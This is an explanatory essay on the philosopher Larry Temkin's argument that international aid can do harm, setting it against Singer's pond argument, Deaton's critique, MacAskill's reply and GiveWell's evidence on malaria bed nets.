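# Larry Temkin on the possible harms of international aid

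## The view Temkin held and what made him doubt it

Larry Temkin is an American moral philosopher, now Distinguished Professor Emeritus at Rutgers University, known for his work on inequality. For most of his life he gave money to charities working in very poor countries and urged his students and others to do the same. In 2016 he began to fear that such giving might do more harm than good in some of the places that need help most. He explained this fear in lectures, then in an article, and then in a book, *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022), though he still donates.

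### Singer's pond

The view that Temkin came to doubt owes most to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who wrote the essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" in 1971. Singer asks the reader to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in would ruin the reader's clothes but save the child, and almost everyone agrees that one must do it. Singer argues that well-off people are in much the same position towards strangers dying of hunger or preventable disease in distant countries, because a donation that costs no more than the clothes could save one of them.

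An online *Study Guide* to the essay sorts the reasoning into four premises and gives each a label. In plain words they run roughly as follows:

1. *Badness.* Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter or medical care are very bad.
2. *Preventability.* Well-off people can prevent some of this suffering and death by donating.
3. *Insignificant sacrifice.* They can do so without giving up anything that matters nearly as much.
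4. *The rescue principle.* If people can prevent something very bad without giving up anything that matters nearly as much, they ought to do it.

It follows that well-off people ought to donate. Singer gives a stronger and a weaker version of the rescue principle. The stronger version, which Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* treats as central to Singer's essay, excuses people only if they would have to sacrifice something of "comparable moral importance". The weaker version excuses them if they would have to sacrifice anything morally significant. In his 2023 review of *Being Good in a World of Need*, the philosopher Marcos Picchio uses the weaker version to introduce Temkin's discussion.

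The second premise is factual, and the pond story gives it no support. In the story, the death is preventable because Singer stipulates that the reader can see the child, knows that wading in will work, and affects nobody else by doing it. To learn whether a cheque to a charity in Boston or London works the same way, one has to look at what charities do and what happens around them. Temkin's doubts begin with this premise. They extend to the third premise once the sacrifice includes losses to people other than the donor, because a gift that saves one child but indirectly causes several other deaths sacrifices something that matters just as much. A person could therefore accept Singer's moral principle in full and still reject the conclusion about donating.

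### Official aid and NGO aid

"Aid" covers two flows of money, and the argument over Temkin depends on distinguishing them. Official aid is money that governments give to other governments, either directly or through bodies such as the World Bank. NGO aid is help delivered by charities and other non-governmental organisations, and only the privately funded part matters here. Singer's readers give to NGOs, but economists who doubt that aid works have, as Picchio points out, mostly written about official aid.

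The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which keeps the statistics for the main donor governments, puts official aid at $174.3 billion for 2025 in *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Of that, $126.4 billion was bilateral and $47.9 billion went through multilateral bodies. The total fell by 23.1% in real terms from the year before, the largest drop on record, and the United States accounted for three quarters of the decline. The total also overstates what poor countries receive, since it includes $23 billion that donor governments spent on refugees inside their own borders.

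Nobody has an equally good figure for NGO aid. Devex's *Could US charitable giving eclipse the government as a source of aid* reports that US private donors gave $35.54 billion to international causes in 2024. That is more than the $29 billion the US government gave in official aid in 2025, though "international causes" covers more than poverty. The last broad worldwide estimate is from 2016, when Development Initiatives' *Private development assistance* put aid from all private sources at $44.6 billion a year, more than half of it from NGOs, and noted that the true amount was higher. Our World in Data's *Most of the world's foreign aid comes from governments, not philanthropic foundations* puts private donors' share of the total at less than 5%, but the underlying data cover large grants and leave out ordinary people's donations, which are the gifts Singer and Temkin write about. The economist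 Angus Deaton, whom Picchio cites on this point, put the unofficial share at 25 to 30% of transfers from rich countries to poor ones.

Official aid and private donations also mix. Governments passed $27 billion of official aid to or through civil society organisations in 2024, according to the OECD's *About the data* (2025), so one charity may spend both taxpayers' and private donors' money in the same district.

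Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reason to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. They work on several causes, including animal welfare and the prevention of human extinction, but Temkin's criticism of the movement over aid concerns the part that tries to find and fund the best charities for people in extreme poverty. That part has concentrated on cheap health measures such as bed nets against malaria. Many donors in this part of the movement rely on GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends a small number of health and poverty programmes on evidence of their cost-effectiveness and also makes grants. In *Podcast Episode 20*, GiveWell says it made nearly $50 million of grants in direct response to the government aid cuts of 2025, out of expected total grantmaking of around $350 million.

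### Temkin as an advocate

Temkin was giving to the poor long before he read Singer. He grew up in Milwaukee with a liberal mother and a conservative father who agreed that people owe something to the less fortunate, and he met his wife in 1971 on a 31-mile sponsored walk against hunger. As a young professor at Rice University, he helped start a club for Oxfam, the development charity. In July 2022 he told the interviewer Ben Yeoh of Then Do Better that students could skip a meal once a week and send its price to Oxfam. At Thanksgiving the club held a banquet where some people, chosen at random, ate well at a table while others sat on the floor. When he finished teaching about obligations to the needy, he left the room while the class took an anonymous collection, which he and his wife matched dollar for dollar. In some years it raised more than $10,000.

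Temkin later spoke publicly for the cause. In a 2019 article with the same main title as his book *Being Good in a World of Need*, he recalls helping to launch two university chapters of Giving What We Can, an effective altruist organisation that encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. He helped launch the Manchester chapter with Singer and the Princeton chapter with the economist Jeffrey Sachs.

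Temkin never accepted all of the movement's philosophy. He is a pluralist about ethics, so he thinks several kinds of reason bear on what a person should do and none always outweighs the others. Outcomes matter, because it is better if fewer children die. Duties also matter, including the duty to help someone in need, which Temkin thinks can be far stronger than many duties not to harm. Stealing a brother's chocolate bar, for example, breaks a duty not to harm, but it is far less serious than letting a child drown. Virtues matter too, because a compassionate or generous person would not ignore people in need. When he was an advocate, his pluralism made the case for giving seem stronger to him than Singer had made it. He said on a John Templeton Foundation podcast that he had taken aid to be one of the "nice cases" in which all the main moral theories agree.

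One of Temkin's examples shows where he disagrees with effective altruism. A man sees a child drowning while he is wearing an expensive watch that water would ruin and that he cannot take off in time. He is about to jump in when he realizes that he could sell the watch, give the money to a good charity and save two children abroad, so he lets the child drown. Temkin thinks there is something deeply wrong with that man. He holds that meeting a person in need face to face creates a special obligation, which can outweigh the general duty to do good. A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes, can still hold that two lives outweigh one wherever they are, but must then approve of the man's choice.

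### The dinner of 3 April 2016

Deaton, a Princeton economist who won the Nobel prize in 2015, had told Temkin several times that Singer and his followers were doing more harm than good. His main reason was that aid makes governments less responsive to their own citizens. Temkin liked and respected Deaton but did not believe this at all. If Singer was doing harm, then so was Temkin, and Temkin found that impossible to take seriously.

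On 3 April 2016 Temkin hosted a dinner at his home. The guests included Deaton, Derek Parfit and Jeff McMahan. Parfit was Temkin's old teacher and, in Temkin's opinion, the greatest moral philosopher then living. McMahan held a senior chair in moral philosophy at Oxford. Deaton made his case again, and Parfit and McMahan argued against it while Temkin mostly listened. Their objections were almost word for word what Temkin had been telling Deaton for years.

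Ordinarily he would have found their agreement reassuring, but this time it bothered him because the dispute was about a factual question, whether aid agencies in Africa and elsewhere were helping on balance. Three people relying on armchair reasoning disagreed with a man who had spent his career studying such facts, and all of them were certain. Tyler Cowen, an economist who reviewed the book in *Larry Temkin takes half a red pill* (2022), was struck by its account of leading philosophers, including Parfit, who "simply refused to believe" that such arguments might be true.

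Deaton seems to have told Temkin nothing new that evening, but Temkin lost confidence in his own side. That is a better reason to investigate the question than to settle it in Deaton's favour. Respected economists disagree about aid, and Sachs, who had spoken alongside Temkin at Princeton, is among its best-known advocates. Temkin seems aware of this difficulty, since Picchio notes that early in the book he acknowledges it may rely too much on Deaton.

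Temkin lay awake most of that night inventing new versions of the pond example, by his count twenty or twenty-five. In one, a tyrant controls the bridge to the child and will let the rescuer cross only in exchange for a gun, which he will use to shoot five people. In another, the tyrant wants only money, but the rescuer knows he will buy guns with it. Temkin thought the rescuer clearly had to save the child in some versions and clearly must not in many others, and he was unsure about the rest. He wondered which versions the real world resembles, and he could not answer that by reflection alone either.

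Temkin had already accepted an invitation to give the Uehiro Lectures, an annual series in practical ethics at Oxford. He had planned to talk about justice, inequality and global health, but by morning he had changed his subject. He was used to writing philosophy by sitting and thinking, and now had to read development economists. He says the rethinking took about five years.

He gave the three lectures on 6, 8 and 10 November 2017. The abstracts in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *2017 Lectures* show how the project grew out of the sleepless night. In the first lecture, Temkin contrasted his pluralism with the instruction to do the most good. The second covered the differences between saving the child and paying an aid organisation: many people stand between the donor and the person in need, some of them may be corrupt, and someone other than the needy may profit from the rescue. The third discussed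 how aid may affect the society around it, and how people who each act rightly could together cause something bad. He turned the third lecture into the article, which the *Journal of Practical Ethics* published in July 2019 with replies from other philosophers. Oxford University Press published the book on 27 January 2022.

### What Temkin claims

Picchio rightly calls the book's thesis "cautionary". Temkin claims that aid can do harm in ways that donors overlook, that the harm may be large where a country is very poor and badly governed, and that he and others had made the ethics of giving look much simpler than it is. He does not claim that giving is wrong. When he describes how a charity's successes may cause losses elsewhere, he adds that the net effect may be negative in some cases but need not be. He remains certain that well-off people who ignore the needy deserve serious moral criticism.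 In his 2025 review of *Being Good in a World of Need*, David O'Brien summarizes the position by saying that the affluent plainly have obligations, but what those obligations require is far from clear.

Temkin holds that people should sometimes help those in desperate need even if doing so may ultimately do more harm than good, a claim that would make little sense if only outcomes counted. He compares it with saving his own mother from drowning when he could have saved five strangers. He thinks he would be right to save her, even though more people would die. His pluralism, which once strengthened the case for aid, now also implies that proof that a certain kind of aid did net harm would not by itself show that nobody should give it.

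Temkin said on the Templeton podcast that he still donates to Oxfam, Doctors Without Borders and three of GiveWell's four top-rated charities. He now pays more attention to poor people outside the poorest countries, where he expects bad government to be less of a problem, and gives more to work on human rights, trafficking and refugees. He has not followed the leaders of effective altruism who shifted their focus from poverty to the risk of human extinction. He told Yeoh that helping the neediest people in the poorest countries should remain near the top of the list, if someone can work out how to do it well.

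Temkin does not measure how much harm aid does. He concedes in the article that he has given no empirical evidence for his worries, and says that social scientists should gather and assess the data. He also admits that he has lain awake worrying that airing his concerns might lead to deaths by giving selfish people an excuse. He wants researchers, aid workers and effective altruists to look for the indirect, long-term and collective effects of aid as hard as they look for the direct ones.

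## How Temkin thinks aid can do harm

Some of the harms that worry Temkin begin with theft or violence. Others can happen even when donors, charities and local staff all behave well, which makes them easier to miss.

### Corruption inside charities and around them

Temkin's example of misconduct inside an aid organisation is Oxfam, which he had supported for decades. Devex's *Learning from our mistakes to build back better*, which gives the charity's side, reports that Oxfam GB dismissed four staff for sexual misconduct in Haiti in 2011 and that three others resigned, including the country director. The article concedes that Oxfam should have been more open at the time about what the allegations were. Temkin told Then Do Better that the scandal was "the tip of the iceberg", but gave no figures. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Government Donors Should Demand More Accountability and Integrity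 from International Aid Charities* also mentions the 2014 arrest of Oxfam's former antifraud chief for embezzlement, but its author knows of no evidence that aid organisations are worse than governments or companies in this respect.

In his second lecture for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Temkin said that charities depend on donations, so they have every reason to publicise their successes and little reason to look for harm they may have caused. He added that independent evaluators may have no means of finding all the harm either. If he is right, the absence of reported harm should not reassure donors much.

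Temkin worries about aid money reaching people who will use it to hurt others, though he can accept an official pocketing a little for himself. He lists many ways such people can get it. A government can charge charities for licences, demand bribes, tax the people who receive help or insist that charities hire its supporters. In war zones fighters often steal food, blankets and vehicles and may trade them for weapons, as the philosopher Leif Wenar notes in *Poverty is No Pond* (2010).

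Governments can also take aid money less visibly, through the exchange rate. Suppose a dollar buys 100 units of local currency on the open market, but the government makes aid agencies change their dollars at an official rate of 49. An agency then gets 49 cents' worth of goods for each dollar, and the government keeps the other 51 cents. Temkin told Then Do Better that the Syrian government, which had gassed its own people, at one point took 51 cents of each dollar from United Nations agencies this way.

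The tyrant on the bridge, whom Temkin imagined during his sleepless night in 2016, shows how such payments complicate Singer's argument. A rescuer who hands over the gun can still save the child with little sacrifice, but the tyrant will then shoot five people. In other versions, the link to the killing is less certain. For example, the tyrant may want ammunition, and the rescuer may be only fairly sure how he will use it. Charities seldom hand over guns, but they do pay fees to governments that also pay soldiers, and it is much harder to say how much of the later violence such a fee makes possible.

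In another version, someone has thrown the child into the pond and now demands payment from the rescuer. Paying saves this child but also makes throwing children into ponds profitable, so the culprit may do it again and others may copy him. Temkin thinks aid can have the same effect. He argues, in a passage of the book that Cowen quotes on Marginal Revolution, that aid can increase the wealth, status and power of the people who caused the suffering.

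The Wilson Quarterly (2008) published an eyewitness account of a very similar case in Burundi. The government had displaced large numbers of people as a counterinsurgency tactic, then called in the United Nations refugee agency and private charities to look after them. The writer, followed by Burundian soldiers, toured a camp where Catholic Relief Services had provided tarpaulins. The writer told the charity's country director that the charity was making this sort of mistreatment cheaper for the government.

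Temkin's worst case is Goma, in what was then Zaire, where vast numbers of Rwandan Hutus fled in 1994. They included organisers of the genocide against the Tutsi. These men dominated the camps, exaggerated the number of refugees, controlled much of the relief supply and prepared new attacks. The camps also held many people who had killed nobody and needed food and clean water to survive. Picchio reads Temkin as rejecting any absolute ban on "dealing with the devil", while insisting that harm to innocent people and benefits to their oppressors count against a rescue. Goma and Burundi show that this kind of harm is real, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens in countries at peace.

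### An engineer changes jobs

Imagine an engineer at a poor country's water ministry who keeps a city's pumps running. An aid group that wants to dig wells in the countryside looks for the best local engineer it can find. Its donors' money lets it offer better pay and shorter hours than the ministry, so she takes the job. The villages get good wells, her family is better off, and the aid group can truthfully report a success. But the ministry has lost one of its few good engineers, and the city's pumps begin to fail.

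Temkin calls this a "brain and character drain", because aid groups want people who are honest and hard-working as well as skilled. Wenar reports that a World Bank agricultural project in Kenya paid its staff 12 to 24 times what a senior economist in the Kenyan government earned. High pay can also draw people into jobs that waste their training. In Kosovo, foreign agencies hired teachers and administrators as drivers and translators.

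When the well project closes, the engineer could go back to the ministry. But by then she is used to the higher salary and may have met people who can help her find work abroad, so she may well move to a rich country that needs her much less. Temkin blames neither her nor the charity, and he notes that emigrants often send money home, which makes up for some of the loss.

Temkin wants donors who care about effectiveness to ask what a charity's local staff would otherwise have done, as well as what else their money could have done. If a charity hires an engineer away from a government ministry to build wells, it counts the wells, but nobody counts the ministry's pumps that break down without her. The size of that loss depends on facts that Temkin does not supply. The country may lose almost nothing if the ministry can soon replace her, or never had money for spare parts anyway. If she was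 one of only three people who understood the system, the harm may outweigh the benefit of the wells. Temkin also worries that small losses may add up where many aid groups recruit from the same few people.

### Deaton's argument about taxes

Deaton makes his case in *The Great Escape* (2013). He grants that aid has paid for roads, dams and clinics that would not otherwise exist. Yet many countries that received a great deal of it have made little lasting progress, and he thinks that aid itself is part of the reason. As Temkin presents it, the argument has five steps:

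1. Lasting development requires a government that can plan and run schools, power supplies, a health system and so on. Charities cannot do this on their own.
2. To do it well, a government must respond to its citizens' needs, interests and will.
3. Taxation pushes governments to respond. People who pay tax expect something in return, and if they get nothing they may stop paying or replace the government.
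4. A government with plenty of aid money needs less tax. Its citizens have a weaker claim to decide how it spends the money, and officials have more reason to please donors.
5. Large flows of aid therefore tend to weaken the responsiveness on which lasting development depends.

Deaton does not confine this to dictatorships. He writes that "even in good environments aid compromises institutions".

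Economists already knew of a similar problem, called the resource curse, in countries rich in oil or minerals, where a small elite often grows wealthy while most people stay poor. A ruler who can sell oil does not need his people's taxes and so has less reason to listen to them. Foreign companies buy from whoever controls the country, which also makes power worth fighting for. On the John Templeton Foundation podcast, Temkin gave the example of the Democratic Republic of Congo, where rival factions have fought for control of its resources and millions have died. Picchio describes Deaton's theory as an "aid curse" that works in much the same way.

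The comparison fits official aid best, because that money can go straight into the treasury as oil revenue does, while a charity that hands out bed nets puts no money there. Deaton thinks charities can still save governments money, since a clinic run by an NGO may free public funds for other uses, and that governments find ways to tax or divert what charities bring in. Picchio thinks this is possible but "hardly decisive". Temkin extends the worry to cash that donors send directly to poor people, which a government can tax once it arrives. On the podcast, Temkin said that most of his worries concern very poor countries where aid is large relative to the economy.

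If Deaton is right about governments, his theory helps explain what Temkin calls the Paradox of Aid, which is that aid does not help in the countries that need it most and is not needed in the countries where it would help most. A good government finds a way to meet its people's basic needs, while a bad one cannot or will not, and tends to obstruct outsiders who try. Temkin reports that many development economists see some truth in this.

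Even if the paradox held everywhere, it would show only that aid is useless. To show that aid is harmful, Deaton must also show that it makes bad governments worse or keeps them bad for longer. The paradox also depends on "help" meaning lasting development, because a vaccine can save a child's life under almost any government. Deaton himself makes an exception for some health programmes.

### Services that governments leave to charities

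Drawing on Deaton, Temkin argues in the 2019 article that a government can become less responsive even if no aid reaches its treasury. When foreign charities treat malaria, feed the hungry and run schools, officials can leave those jobs to them. If people still go without, officials can blame the charities for breaking their promises or say, truthfully or not, that the state has no money. He makes the argument without using the economists' term for it, moral hazard, which means that someone has less reason to meet a responsibility because others will bear the consequences of neglecting it.

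Wenar points out that citizens also have less reason to demand better from their government when a foreign charity provides their basic services. He adds that planners who expect charities to step in find it easier to ignore the poorest citizens. When he was writing, foreign-funded NGOs provided a significant share of basic services in dozens of countries.

Moral hazard challenges private donors more directly than the argument about taxes does, because a charity can cause it just by doing its job. An excellent clinic may even be worse in this way than a poor one, since a government can rely on it more safely. But the size of the harm depends on what the government would have done otherwise. If the government would have built a clinic itself, the charity has partly wasted its money. If not, people have gained a clinic, and the only loss is any public anger that might one day have forced the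 government to act.

### Foreign priorities

Each aid group has its own aims and ideas about how to pursue them, and the people it serves may want something else. Temkin thinks this raises hard questions about paternalism and respect for local ways of life. It also gives him another reason to worry about government, because a minister who depends on foreign money has to keep foreigners happy and can do so without answering to citizens, even if the foreigners' aims are admirable.

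Dealing with many donors also takes time. Wenar cites a United Nations report that at one point some 40 donors had 2,000 separate projects in Tanzania. Official donors often demand long reports, which take civil servants away from running programmes.

But it is not always clear whose priorities count as local. Wenar notes that working through village elders gives them more power, and that elders are often the most conservative people in the village. If the elders object to a project that teaches women to read, a charity that defers to them may fail the women. The complaint about foreign priorities is much stronger when outsiders override the people they mean to help than when they override those people's leaders.

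### What Temkin owes to other critics

These worries are not new, and Temkin does not claim they are. On corruption and bad incentives, he cites Deaton, Wenar, and the economists William Easterly, who wrote *The White Man's Burden* (2006), and Dambisa Moyo, who wrote *Dead Aid*. Easterly and Moyo are much more hostile to aid than Temkin is, and both write mainly about official aid.

Temkin is closer to Wenar, who had also written about the resource curse and about projects that hire skilled people away from more useful work. Wenar declines to say whether official aid or NGO aid does more good than harm. He concludes only that some aid probably leaves some people worse off even when it is beneficial overall, and that donors can hardly ever reliably estimate the overall effects of their gifts. Temkin starts from much the same uncertainty but spends more time on the possibility that aid does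 more harm than good overall, and on what a decent person should do if it does.

### His objections to Deaton

Deaton concludes that donors should stop paying for direct aid in the poorest countries and look for other ways to help. He approvingly quotes the economist Jagdish Bhagwati, who thought it was easier to spend more money well "for Africa" than in Africa. Deaton's concern with the combined effect of charities also gives him a reason not to exempt every charity that does more good than harm by itself. Temkin analyses this problem as an each-we dilemma. He takes Deaton's arguments seriously but does not accept the conclusion.

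Temkin begins with the Paradox of Aid. If aid fails where governments are bad, it fails the people who most need help, because they already have bad governments. Withdrawing aid will not by itself give them good ones. Donors seem able only to help these people under a bad government or let them suffer under one, and helping looks plainly better. This is a fair point, but it does not fully answer Deaton's argument, because aid might be what keeps the bad government in power.

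Temkin sees this and offers a reply on Deaton's behalf. A government that lost its aid would have to raise more in tax, and the most sustainable way to do that would be to adopt policies that helped its poorest citizens earn enough to pay some. That might happen, but a ruler who lost aid might also squeeze more money out of his people or sell more minerals.

Temkin also objects that Deaton would abandon people in need now for a benefit that may never come. Suppose, for illustration, that ending aid to a country would lead to 10,000 deaths and had a one in five chance of causing reforms that later saved 100,000 lives. On average, that would save 20,000 lives, twice as many as would be lost. But there would be a four in five chance that 10,000 people would die and no reform would follow. Temkin points out that if ending aid did save more lives on average, effective altruism would support Deaton's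 position.

Temkin would still hesitate, and he compares aid with the search for survivors days after an earthquake. The money spent on such a search would almost certainly save more people elsewhere, but most of us admire the rescuers and would think less of a society that never tried. He is unwilling to "sacrifice the current needy on the altar of need minimization".

The comparison is limited because a search through rubble does not normally hurt anyone, whereas Deaton claims that aid makes other people worse off. If he is right, the donor is more like the rescuer who must deal with the tyrant on the bridge. Temkin's own example therefore suggests that donors cannot decide whether to give based on urgency alone, without some idea of how much harm the aid will do.

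### What he advises donors to do

Temkin advises donors to focus on badly-off people rather than badly-off countries, a change he has made in his own giving. According to the aid researcher Terence Wood's summary of the book in Devpolicy's *Is it morally wrong to donate to NGOs?* (2023), donors could give more to poor people at home and to NGOs in countries that depend less on aid (Wood's example is Indonesia rather than Liberia). They could also support fairer trade, a stronger international rule of law and more migration from poor countries. Wood likes the idea of a stronger rule of law but is unsure which NGOs are successfully promoting it.

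A donor who follows Temkin's advice about countries and avoids the most aid-dependent ones will often have to pass over the people who are worst off. Temkin understates this drawback. In the 2019 article, he supports the advice by saying that the overwhelming majority of the world's neediest people live in China and India. This was no longer true by then, as more than half of those in extreme poverty lived in sub-Saharan Africa, where many of the most aid-dependent countries are.

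Temkin thinks that donors together should support emergency relief, development and changes to the laws and institutions that keep people poor, though an individual donor might reasonably pick just one of these. He would like to see more work on institutions, since aid groups tend to prefer goals such as clean water that outsiders can achieve. He expects many people to call this unrealistic, and replies that nobody will ever deal with the causes of need without making a start.

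Temkin's exception for desperate need, which can justify help even if it does some harm in the long run, also applies in badly governed countries. He does not say how desperate the need must be. Children in the poorest countries die of malaria and diarrhoea every year, so an exception for people who will die without help could cover much of the aid that Deaton wants to stop.

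## Whether carefully chosen charities escape the criticism

An effective altruist can accept much of what Temkin fears about aid in general and still think that the best charities avoid those harms. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, argues for this in *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism* (2019), which appeared alongside Temkin's article. He complains that Temkin lists possible harms without asking how likely or large they are, and he counts over 150 uses of words like "possible", "may" and "might". Almost any action might harm someone. Buying goods made in a poor country could draw skilled workers away from other jobs or help a company bribe officials, but MacAskill doubts that Temkin would tell people to buy only local goods.

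### What the sceptics studied

MacAskill points out that Deaton, Easterly and Moyo concentrate on official aid rather than NGOs, and mainly ask whether aid makes economies grow. He thinks a reasonable person could conclude either that aid raises growth modestly or that the data are too poor to tell. But bed nets are meant to keep children alive, and they can do that even if the economy grows no faster.

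The record on health is much better, and Deaton agrees. He writes in *The Great Escape* that health campaigns, such as the eradication of smallpox and the campaign against river blindness, have saved millions of lives. Easterly praises many of the same programmes. According to MacAskill, the end of smallpox has saved over 60 million lives since 1980, and international aid paid for a third of the effort.

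MacAskill's use of these examples is hard to reconcile with his point about official aid. Governments and international bodies did much of the work on smallpox and river blindness. If the failures of official aid are weak evidence about NGOs, its successes should be weak evidence too. MacAskill could answer that a vaccine protects a child equally well whoever pays for it. That is plausible, but the effect on the government may well depend on who pays and how much.

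Deaton's exception for health also has limits. As Picchio notes, Deaton considers whether campaigns against a single disease might make it harder to build a general system of local clinics. He raises this only briefly and still sees a possible role for foreign aid in some health projects.

Finally, MacAskill argues that donors do not have to fund typical programmes. A donor choosing one charity learns little from the average success of aid, just as someone who wants to know whether turmeric relieves depression would learn little from the average success of herbal remedies. The philosopher Keith Horton had called this strategy "narrowing down" in *Aid Agencies* (2011). A donor who cannot judge aid as a whole can look for one kind of aid with good enough effects, and might then have a duty to fund it. Horton also found that reliable data on NGOs were scarce. He quoted two researchers who complained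 in 1996 that donors had no independent guide and had to choose "by an act of faith".

GiveWell now publishes such a guide. According to Devpolicy, Temkin thinks effective altruists are far too confident that they can pick the best projects. Bed nets are a good test of that confidence because few aid programmes have better evidence.

### The evidence on bed nets

The Against Malaria Foundation buys insecticide-treated nets, and national malaria programmes usually organise their free distribution. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) relies on a 2018 review in which Pryce and colleagues examined 23 studies and found that nets cut malaria cases by 45% and significantly reduced child deaths from all causes. The result on deaths is especially useful because it does not depend on correctly identifying which children died of malaria.

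GiveWell uses such results to estimate the cost of saving a life. In Uganda, it estimates that $1 million lets about 45,000 more children under five sleep under a net, at roughly $22 per child. Each net protects a child for about two years. Without nets, malaria would kill about 0.64% of these children a year, and nets reduce that by 51%. Multiplying these numbers gives about 294 deaths averted, at $3,400 each. GiveWell then makes further adjustments, some raising the cost and others lowering it, and arrives at about $5,000.

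In May 2026 GiveWell made its largest grant so far, giving the Against Malaria Foundation $276 million towards 92 million nets for the Democratic Republic of Congo. It expects the nets to avert 67,000 deaths (*Against Malaria Foundation*, 2026), which works out at about $4,100 per death. Its grants to the foundation in 2022–2024 averaged $5,500 per life saved (*Our Top Charities*). These figures are uncertain. For the Congo grant, the 25th to 75th percentile range of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimate runs from about a third of its best guess to 30% above it.

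Before making the grant, GiveWell checked whether earlier campaigns in Congo had worked. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* (2026) describes how its researchers used a national survey from 2023–24 to compare households that lived fairly near each other but on opposite sides of a province border, where only one side had recently received nets. They found that the campaigns reduced malaria infections and child deaths. According to *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* (2026), GiveWell also paid a Congolese firm to interview households and community leaders, who confirmed records of the nets they had received.

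### What GiveWell subtracts

Some of the nets that GiveWell pays for would have reached people anyway. Without GiveWell's grant, the Global Fund, a large international funder of malaria programmes, would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets in Congo. Now it will spend roughly that much on delivery while the Against Malaria Foundation buys the nets. GiveWell therefore credits its grant with only 46 million additional nets, half of the number it is funding. In Uganda, GiveWell cut its estimate by 32% to account for displaced funding. It also worries about later years, because it will provide around two-thirds of the money for Congo's next round of campaigns and other funders may respond by doing less.

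People do not always use nets as intended. A 2015 *New York Times* article reported that some were fishing with them, which might deplete fish stocks because the mesh is so fine. MacAskill replies that the article relied on one study of households along Lake Tanganyika and offered no evidence that the nets had depleted any stocks. He adds that more than 80% of the foundation's nets are hanging six months after delivery. GiveWell assumes a lower rate of use, 63%. It found that over 80% of infants in Congo slept under a net just after a campaign, but only about half did two years later, mainly because nets wear out. Low use makes nets less cost-effective but not harmful. Damage to a fishery would be a separate harm to other people.

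Mosquitoes can also become resistant to the insecticide. GiveWell estimates that resistance makes nets 5% to 30% less effective, depending on the place and the type of net, and manufacturers have developed new nets to counter it. This estimate doesn't measure how much each distribution of nets adds to the resistance. MacAskill concedes that nets probably add to it somewhat, though malaria experts still recommend them.

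The Against Malaria Foundation may also draw government staff away from other work, much as the water ministry lost its engineer. The foundation had only 15 employees in October 2025, according to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2025), so it can hardly have hired away many civil servants. But health ministries have to run the campaigns, and their staff could be doing other work. GiveWell values the ministries' contribution at about $0.15 to $0.35 per net and subtracts the good it might have done elsewhere. The evidence for this figure is thin because it comes from one distribution in Malawi in 2012. In Congo, the grant will support 31 campaigns, up from 21 in the previous cycle. GiveWell fears that this could overburden the national malaria programme, so it made the money for five extra campaigns conditional on the programme's agreement.

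MacAskill is right, then, that GiveWell had looked into several of Temkin's worries. It even asks what local staff would otherwise be doing, a question Temkin wants donors to ask. But its adjustments for displaced funding mostly concern other foreign funders. They do not measure whether a government becomes less responsive when foreigners protect its citizens from malaria, which is the harm Deaton cares about most.

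### When is Deaton right?

Picchio thinks Temkin spends too much of the book on the question "What if Deaton is right?" and should have asked "When is Deaton right?" Aid might weaken government only in some countries, or only in certain amounts or forms. Picchio thinks the evidence better supports asking this narrower question, and that the question leaves room for effective altruists to fund health programmes.

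In a footnote in the book, Temkin responds to the distinction between official aid and NGO aid. He suggests that most development economists would accept that the two differ only in degree, and that the problems of one therefore also affect the other. He bases this on his own survey of the research. Picchio objects that he cites no literature for it, and that elsewhere he leaves the assessment of evidence to social scientists.

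The example of bed nets partly supports Temkin. Private donors may buy the nets, but the Global Fund, which gets most of its money from governments, often pays to deliver them, and the national malaria programme organises the campaign. It would be odd to treat this as wholly unlike official aid. Still, the difference in degree can be very large, because a ruler can spend a grant to the treasury on soldiers, while bed nets are much less useful to him.

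The political theorist Theodore Lechterman thinks better trials could not settle the matter. In *Being Good in a World of Uncertainty* (2019), he argues that randomised trials cannot measure systemic or long-term effects, so a charity can score very well on them and still be counterproductive in the long run. A trial of bed nets compares people who receive nets with people who do not, but both groups usually live under the same government. If the nets made that government less responsive, both groups would suffer, and the comparison would not reveal it. GiveWell's comparison across Congo's province borders has the same limitation.

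Lechterman compares such a charity to a diet of sugar, which would look excellent if researchers measured only short-term energy. He would rather call the diet ineffective than say that effective nutrition conflicts with good health, and he recommends a similarly broad definition of effectiveness for charities. Evaluators would then weigh lives saved against any damage to institutions, and would sometimes decide that saving the lives justified the damage. This is sensible, but evaluators would still need to measure the damage. Lechterman admits that this is hard with current methods, and suggests that donors may have most reason to fund research into measuring it.

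MacAskill says there is no solid case that bed nets do significant long-run harm. That is true of the evidence he discusses, but it is less reassuring because the trials could not have detected such harm. This limitation is no reason to believe the harm exists. Economists have to look for such harm in other ways, such as by comparing countries or studying what happens to public services when an NGO arrives.

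MacAskill also has a reply that does not depend on bed nets. He thinks Singer's argument is really about whether well-off people may spend their money on luxuries. Even if every development programme did more harm than good, they could still use their money to help others. By his rough estimates, $10,000 could spare 1.2 million hens from battery cages, or prevent 20 years' worth of unnecessary imprisonment through criminal justice reform. Temkin agrees that the well-off may not simply keep their money, but this reply leaves open how a donor could help people in poor countries, such as a child in Congo.

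### The reservoir

Temkin anticipates the suggestion that donors should simply choose charities that do more good than harm. He replies that even if every charity passed this test, they might together do more harm than good. This would be an each-we dilemma, a term he takes from Parfit. Fishermen often face one, because each does better by catching more fish, whatever the others do, but if they all catch more, the stock collapses and they all lose.

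Temkin uses his Disperse Additional Burdens View to explain how donors who all want to help the same people could get into the same kind of trouble as fishermen who each want fish for themselves. The view holds that it is generally better to spread a burden thinly over very many people than to put a smaller total burden heavily on a few. Suppose an aid group could relieve the hunger of 1,000 people for fifty years or of 4 million people for one week. The larger group would get 4 million weeks of relief and the smaller group only 2.6 million. Temkin says many people would still help the 1,000, because one week without hunger makes little difference to a life.

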